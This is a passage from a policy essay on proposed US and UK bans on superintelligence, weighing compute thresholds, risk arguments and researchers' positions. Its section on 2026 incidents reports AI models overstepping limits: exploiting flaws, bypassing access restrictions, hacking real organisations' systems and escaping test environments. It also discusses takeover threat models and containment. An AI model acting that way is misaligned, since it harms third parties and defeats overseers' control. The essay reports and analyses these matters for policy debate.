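Legislators could avoid many of these arguments by limiting the compute used to train a model, because no one would have to define intelligence. The 10^25 threshold for the American pause is the clearest rule in either bill. Another Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

Both limits would become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers needed only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 4 × 10^24 in 2029, below both limits. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not add to the training total.

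A fixed limit can be too strict as well as too lax. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that repeated the same training run today would exceed the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, although the resulting model would be far behind the frontier and no more dangerous than GPT-4 was in 2023.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act would partly remedy this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI, which would take effect if Congress approved it. That is better than a permanently fixed number, but Congress would have to act about as often as the algorithms improved, and it has not acted that quickly on AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, but with many governments involved.

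A better law would probably use compute to decide which developers to inspect, and tests of specific abilities to decide what to forbid. The British draft has some of the provisions this would need, including unannounced tests and ministerial rules on how to measure the four skills. It leaves the hardest part, deciding how much of each skill is too much, to future ministers and their expert advisers.

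### Support and prospects

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the British government declined to back it. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government did not think a ban was the "right approach", although ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course by supporting the bill and using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, but were a small minority of the two houses'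 well over 1,000 members. A larger group of more than 125, which Sobel had joined earlier, supported ControlAI's less specific call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support, and MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. Press coverage does not make clear what happened that day. MPs usually run out of time on such Fridays before they reach bills low on the list, and a single objection can then stop a bill from proceeding without debate.

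Burnham had come closer to Sobel's view of the danger by 30 November, when he warned in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office that AI able to build itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". He proposed a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, under which AI would do what people want and people could tell when it was going wrong and step in. If governments made that a condition for building a system, they would in effect ban superintelligence until somebody learned how to control it. Burnham did not propose that condition or mention a ban. He asked companies to be open about risks and to accept independent checks.

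Unlike the British bill, the American one has supporters who work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and Cerón Uribe thinks nobody should take that gamble. Cappelletti reported that another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand AI, but they are too few to show what most employees at these companies think.

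The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, Cappelletti wrote, because Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, two other representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Sanders seemed to be looking beyond the current Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as quoted by Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

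## The argument from danger, premise by premise

Supporters of both bills think superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, or how to show beforehand that one is safe.
3. Failure could be catastrophic and irreversible for everyone, including the country that built it.
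4. No benefit available now justifies that risk.
5. Therefore a state should not build superintelligence or allow anyone to build it on its territory.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes the whole argument in a short essay. Miotti runs ControlAI, the group behind the British draft. Premises 1 to 4 are about the whole world, but the conclusion is about a single state, so a reader could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

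### How soon developers could succeed

The first half of premise 1 is easy to establish. Some developers have put superintelligence in their company names, and Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

Timing is harder. The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model guesses the next word-piece in text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over all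 the word-pieces in the test text, and a lower loss is better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct word-piece a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model scored 0.76, or about 47%, and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or close to 50%.

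Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This does not show that AI itself is accelerating sevenfold. The new trend rests on less than a year of data, and METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's and METR's indices of what finished models can do have no matching break in 2026. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out post-training.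 A government that tracked only loss would have missed the jump in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

The data may have technical problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast progress will end when that backlog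 runs out.

METR's other November finding, that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, has similar weaknesses. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, so readers cannot easily judge for themselves. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain a year later.

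*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether benchmarks predict useful work at all. Extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models on 1 September could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Data on work inside OpenAI implied about 12 minutes, and data from Google about 9. Part of the gap arises because the extrapolation uses the best model from any company. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

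*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses that METR has also found in AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this matters for any forecast in which AI soon takes over its own development.

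However, an assistant that fails most long assignments can still speed up research if people can easily check its successes, as they can in mathematics and much of programming. Forecasters who expected slow progress have also done badly. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR already estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert around 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours).

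"May succeed within years" therefore seems a fair reading, but nobody can responsibly give a date. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The same researchers gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Their answers also predate three years of fast progress.

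### Control, and the incidents of 2026

Developers adjust an AI system's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and then infer how it will behave elsewhere. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can edit the weights to install a particular goal, or say with certainty why a model made a choice. According to Miotti, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that people understand perhaps 3% of a model's workings. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites "uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight.

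Showing in advance that a system is safe is a separate problem, which developers struggle with even for existing models. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own test results and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. Waiting to see whether something goes wrong is a reasonable way to gain confidence in a model that people can withdraw, but it could be fatal with a superintelligence.

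Pachocki's loss data make capabilities look even harder to predict. Developers can forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but they learn what the model can do by trying it. In a comment Mowshowitz reprints, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart.

Models have also exceeded their instructions in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed unintended actions by their agents in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact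 minimal.

Other cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers in four tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

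Anthropic argues that such behaviour is rare. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe as the first four. But many of those records involved no hacking task, so the search does not give a useful rate of such behaviour. In the British test, where the model had a hard task, a live connection and no cyber safeguards, it overstepped in about one run in five. Anthropic also took more than six months to find one of the first four incidents, which dated from January.

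These cases are poor evidence that AI systems want to escape or take power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to lax security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People could stop the models throughout. The cases may also be a poor guide to superintelligence, because a more capable model might better understand what its users meant and stay within bounds.

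Still, the last of those faults is close to what people who fear superintelligence describe. In pursuing a goal, the model bypassed an obstacle that people had put there for a reason. A more capable system would find more ways to do this. The incidents therefore give premise 2 limited support. They are evidence that a leading developer, trying hard, cannot yet reliably train its models to respect limits, but they do not establish that nobody ever will.

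Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the danger as a fixed number and argues that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is surely right, but it is a stronger reason to lift a ban once methods for doing these things exist than to go ahead before they do. Anthropic's first step towards slowing down is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator instead of stopping. The comparison assumes that there is a cliff nearby, which Amodei might not grant, but two weeks is certainly a short time to solve a problem that remains unsolved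 after years of work.

### How bad failure could be

A weapon normally does more harm to its target than to its owner. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence may not follow this pattern, because a race to build it could end with AI dominating every country, including the winner. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers of advanced AI, such as new biological weapons and wars. They treat loss of control differently because AI systems that had permanently disempowered people might kill them, either to prevent them from building competitors or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

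Critics can reply that this requires a machine able to beat every human defence, and that intelligence may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. New inventions also take time to procure and produce. But delay helps people only if they notice that something is wrong. A system that was useful and seemed obedient would have little reason to hurry, and its owners would willingly build the factories it asked for.

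Since nobody can observe the probability of such an event, people often turn to surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest in 2023, contacting people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. About 15% replied, giving a sample of 2,778. In one question, the researchers asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform people at all tasks, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The median probability for that outcome was 5%, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

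The wording of the question affected the answers. The median estimate was 5% in a group asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% in another group asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The average answer to the first question was higher than the median, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

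Prominent individuals give figures in a similar range. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Amodei, who put the probability of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. These estimates are for different outcomes, neither of which is quite extinction.

I would not defend any of these numbers to the nearest ten points — but precision matters less than one might think.

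If the survey's median of 5% were fifty times too high, the true risk would be one in a thousand. In Britain alone, which has about 69 million people, the expected loss would still be about 69,000 lives. Governments regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are less likely and far smaller. To reject premise 3, a critic needs a reason to think the risk is negligible, and disagreement among experts is not one.

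### The cost of waiting

The case against premise 4 is that a halt would also kill people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A society can resume research after a halt, but that would not help the people who died in the meantime.

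Counting deaths gives a rough comparison of the two dangers. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 300 million deaths that could have been prevented, just under 4% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold would fall below 1 point.

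So premise 4 is not obviously true. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and expects superintelligence to cure nearly everything has a coherent reason to reject it. However, the calculation leaves out future generations, who could still benefit from a cure that arrived ten years late but would never exist if humanity went extinct. Anyone who gives them much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk.

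The calculation also counts benefits that lesser systems might provide as benefits of superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would prevent only the cures that require it, while a wider ban would prevent others too. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. Researchers therefore could not train a new medical model on the same scale as R1.

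Sceptics' arguments against the danger also weaken the case against a halt. If laboratories, clinical trials and factories would slow a hostile superintelligence, they would also slow a helpful one, so a halt would postpone fewer cures. If Naam is right to doubt how much useful work AI can do, a halt would likewise sacrifice fewer benefits. Amodei expects enormous benefits but still wants developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

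### Why one state might abstain alone

If the four premises are true, nobody should build superintelligence for now, but it does not follow that one country should abstain while others carry on. A farmer can agree that everyone should stop pumping from a shrinking aquifer and still see no point in being the only one to stop. Scher and colleagues accept similar premises but want a halt that covers every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

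Miotti tries to close the gap by appealing to self-interest, arguing that no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Like Leahy and Alfour's similar argument, this works only if nobody could ever control a superintelligence, which is a stronger claim than premise 2.

A country has other reasons to abstain alone, even if it is not certain that control is impossible. Its own laboratories are a source of danger, and closing them removes it. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With four developers, it is about 19%. By the calculation above, a reduction of 4 percentage points could be worth a ten-year delay.

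The risks from different developers are probably not independent, though, because developers use similar methods. If one fails to control its system, the others probably will too. Closing one laboratory would then mostly delay the danger, and could increase it if that laboratory was the most careful of the five. This reason for abstaining is therefore much stronger for the United States, which could close most of the leading developers at once, than for a country with one laboratory.

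A country also adds to the danger by racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition for superintelligence encourages governments and companies to neglect safety, and that fear of a rival's breakthrough could start a war. They do not think China is committed to such a race yet, and they recommend that the United States act on safety both on its own and in cooperation with other countries. A domestic ban would go further by giving rivals less to fear. This would work only if rivals believed the ban was real, and they might suspect that it hid a secret military project.

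The remaining reason is moral and does not depend on changing what anyone else does. People in Kenya or Peru would share the risk from an American superintelligence, but they have no vote in American elections and nobody has asked for their consent. People often impose risks on strangers without their agreement, as airlines do by flying over houses. But the risk to each house is tiny, many of the occupants fly too, and a court can award damages after a crash, none of which is true of a 1% chance of extinction.

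"Someone else will do it anyway" is usually a poor excuse for doing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refused, a more zealous chemist would take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept, because the outcome would be slightly better, leaves out something about responsibility for one's own actions. A state that refuses to build superintelligence can likewise argue that it is responsible for its own part in the danger, even if another state would build it anyway.

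Applying this to states raises two difficulties. The first is that people who would die without new medicines have not consented to a halt either. One can answer that exposing people to a new danger is worse than being slow to rescue them, but utilitarians generally reject that distinction. The second is that a government, unlike George, has a duty to protect millions of people. If its abstention let a more reckless developer take the lead, the people who never consented would be in greater danger. Refusing to impose a risk is a good reason for a ban at home when the ban leaves the total danger the same or lower. When a ban would raise the danger, the government has to decide whether avoiding a part in creating the risk is worth the harm to everyone else.

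## What leading researchers ask of governments

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a handful of other scientists accept most of the argument that AI is dangerous but want different things from governments, although reporters often group them together as people who want to halt AI. Hinton wants companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it. David Krueger, who studied under Bengio, would scrap the world's advanced AI chips if nothing milder worked. The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, wants superintelligence to arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

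### The open letters

Two open letters in 2023 made the fear of an AI catastrophe widely known. Bengio signed the March letter, which asked laboratories to pause, but they carried on. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by October it had about 800 million users a week, up from roughly 100 million a month at the start of 2023, as Patriquin (2025) noted in *They say Canada’s AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers signed the second letter, a single sentence initiated by Krueger, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which they could do without changing their plans because the letter proposed no policy.

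The Future of Life Institute, another US non-profit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories do call for a policy. They want governments or others to prohibit superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists other early signatories, including the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute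 has since listed 134,015 signatures. Anyone can sign online, so the total measures public support rather than expert opinion.

Under the condition about public support, the prohibition would stay until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if researchers proved that they could control one. This answers the complaint that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk, but the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or who would impose the prohibition. A national ban, a treaty or a private agreement between companies would all fit the wording, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to a unilateral ban or to a conditional one.

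Signatories disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary", while Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance" towards it. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus but omits the one about public support. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz interprets the text as a shared position that, under present conditions, nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

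Politicians can confuse the researchers' statements. Luc Thériault, the Canadian MP who proposed that the House of Commons ethics committee study AI, said the 2025 statement inspired him but then described the 2023 sentence about pandemics and nuclear war (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025).

### Hinton: prove it is safe before release

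Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. In September 2026 he told Australian radio that nobody knows whether people can control systems smarter than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems before finding out. Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that he also called Amodei's appeal to slow down sensible.

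Hinton's most specific request is for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies must collect evidence and submit it to independent reviewers before selling a medicine, and he thinks frontier AI developers should have to do the same. He discussed the idea in an October interview, soon after a closed briefing for US senators. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said governments might have only a year or two to prepare. He also said AI development will not stop, because AI is too useful in science, medicine and education and too many people profit from it.

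This is compatible with his signature on the 2025 statement, since a government could approve most models and still prohibit superintelligence. But approval before release would come too late to prevent some of the accidents that worry him. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that last summer an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator that reviewed models only before sale would have had no authority over that test.

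In October, Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 others signed a letter asking for an international body to standardise containment, the methods that keep a model inside its test environment. Companies would report every failure to this body, which would eventually make the reports public. The letter's recommendations would not limit what anyone may build, so a country could adopt all of them and still race for superintelligence.

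Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20%. He defends acting on such a figure by saying that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The comparison works well for humanity as a whole, though it ignores the benefits AI might bring. It works badly for a single country, because a passenger who refuses to board is safe, whereas a country that refuses to build superintelligence still faces the risk if somebody else builds it.

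In November Hinton went further and said people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, as Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. This was a judgement about the past, and he has not asked any government to undo the technology. The approval system he wants would have no end date, since each new model would need approval.

### Bengio: regulate together and build something safer

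Bengio wants developers to prove more than Hinton's drug-style system would require, and to do it earlier. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that "no company and no country" should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy, and could go ahead once they had the proof. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report incidents. These rules would apply everywhere under international agreements (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

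Bengio gave three reasons for concern: terrorists could misuse AI, a few people could use it to seize power, and people could lose control of it. Unlike those who worry only about loss of control, he also fears concentrated power. In his 2024 essay *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he warned that solving one of these problems while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake. He suggested a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, jointly controlled by several governments, so that no single company or state could own the most powerful systems. He also warned that a treaty would not work until somebody developed a reliable way to check compliance.

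Bengio's advice for Canada is close to the opposite of non-pursuit. In October 2025 he said the country was "too small by itself to have an influence" and should join with the European Union and other allies to write rules and develop safer AI. He argued that middle powers could still compete at the frontier if they worked together, and that it would be a "huge mistake" to think it was too late to catch up (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*).

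His own attempt is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Most leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals, but LawZero's core model would have no goals and would only make honest predictions about how the world works (Fortune, 2026). Scientists could use it for research, and it could check what other companies' agents were about to do. If an agent was about to run a piece of code, for example, the model would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the code if that chance was too high.

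LawZero's design is sensible, but a model without goals can still help people with bad goals. Someone could ask it which of a hundred plans was most likely to succeed and then carry out that plan. LawZero also has to keep up with far richer companies, because a weak model would be poor at judging a strong agent. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which is a lot for a non-profit but less than half the estimated cost of a single leading training run in 2025.

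That month Bengio also urged employees of frontier companies who put safety first to leave. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, admits that people inside have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their work does too little to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing its next model. He turned to employees partly because he does not expect governments to regulate in time.

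These researchers are in roughly the position of Williams's chemist, George. If the careful ones leave, less careful people may take their places. Bengio's case is stronger than George's in that experienced AI researchers are scarce, so a company might struggle to replace many at once. It would be weaker if only a few left, since the company could then carry on at the same speed with fewer people inside to object. Bengio also makes clear that he is recruiting for LawZero.

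### Krueger and MIRI: stop the race

Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, doubts that the proof Hinton and Bengio want will be available soon. He told the Canadian ethics committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment should be expected to change this in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted.

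He therefore asked for an immediate international slowdown or pause. He said governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, in reply to the argument that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Closing the factories would be possible because so few companies can make these chips. He accepted that measures requiring less sacrifice might be enough, but thought even getting rid of the chips and factories would be worth it.

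People would lose a great deal, including AI they already use, because the same chips run today's chatbots and medical research. A secret stock of chips would also become more valuable once everyone else's were gone, so inspectors would have to be very sure they had found them all. Still, the proposal is a good answer to the claim that nobody *could* stop the race, though it leaves open how to persuade the United States, China and Taiwan to agree.

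Krueger named no condition for ending the pause. A technical solution might not satisfy him, because he expects even an obedient superintelligence to take people's jobs and much of their political power.

Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, made a narrower request to the same committee in November 2025. He wanted to keep self-driving cars, present-day chatbots and AI tools for finding drugs, and to stop only "the race to AIs that exceed humans in every way". He said governments could do this by restricting specialised chips and large data centres. He argued that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably escape control and cause human extinction.

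When an MP asked whether the most extreme measure should be a moratorium, Bourgon called the problem one of coordination. He told the committee that Canada "cannot do this alone", and that one actor slowing down because the risk seems too great "does not really help avert anyone else building" a dangerous system. His organisation is among those that most want superintelligence stopped, and its draft agreement would bind many states.

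### The AI Futures Project: delay until 2040

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan from the AI Futures Project. It makes its recommendation through a story in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence by a decade. Axios' *First look* summarised the request as a "verified slowdown", with companies open about everything except their models' weights.

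The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, use sales records to track down old ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side could inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend years working on alignment inside data centers they could not leave. Superintelligence would follow once people were confident that the work had succeeded.

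Alexander's main reason for not waiting longer is that agreements do not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The paper also estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs will become small enough to hide.

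The date is therefore a compromise between building too early and waiting until the agreement fails. It depends heavily on inspectors accounting for 98.5% of the chips. If they missed a tenth, a cheater would have more than six times as much hidden compute, and the safe delay could be much shorter. Alexander would accept a later date, even 2100, if trustworthy AI advised it. One reader of the announcement objected that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make this deal would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands.

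A state that followed the plan would keep building frontier AI throughout, under a limit, rather than ban it permanently. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and they expect AI to make people enormously richer before 2040.

### Researchers and advisers who reject such limits

Opponents of a halt dispute different premises of the argument for it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI appears to accept that control is unsolved, but he disputes the unstated premise that researchers could solve it just as well if AI capabilities stopped advancing. In September 2026 he said that developers need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, and Fortune (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also hope it will help do so. A halt is meant to give people time to solve control, but if Pachocki and these executives are right, it would also take away the best tools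 for the work.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project shares much of this view, since its plan also relies on very capable AI to do the alignment research. But it wants that research done under a ceiling on AI capabilities, with the race suspended, while the companies are trying to do it at full speed. Pachocki's argument is therefore a strong objection to Krueger's pause, but it has little force against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would let developers keep improving weaker systems.

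Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, called Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate of the chance of catastrophe "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was wrong in 2016, when he expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years or perhaps ten and said hospitals should stop training new ones. He also admits that his estimates are guesses and that he can say only that the risk is well above 1% and well below 99%. Both men therefore agree that nobody can calculate the number, but Huang sees this as a reason to set the figure aside, while Hinton sees it as a reason for caution. Yet Huang, whose company sells most of the chips in question, said in the same interview that laboratories without control of their AI should not release it.

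Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has denied that language models lead to human-level intelligence and that AI threatens human survival. In 2024 he argued that these models lacked real reasoning, planning, lasting memory and an understanding of the physical world. The models' progress in mathematics since then has weakened his claim about reasoning more than his claim about the physical world.

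Antoine Guilmain, a Canadian technology lawyer who testified beside Bourgon, questioned the timing. He said that superintelligence is an idea from the 1950s and will not arrive overnight. He wanted Parliament to look for gaps in existing law before writing more, and warned that Quebec's privacy law had put small businesses in an impossible position. His evidence about small businesses is persuasive on rules for *using* AI, but it has little bearing on a superintelligence ban, which would affect a few very large companies.

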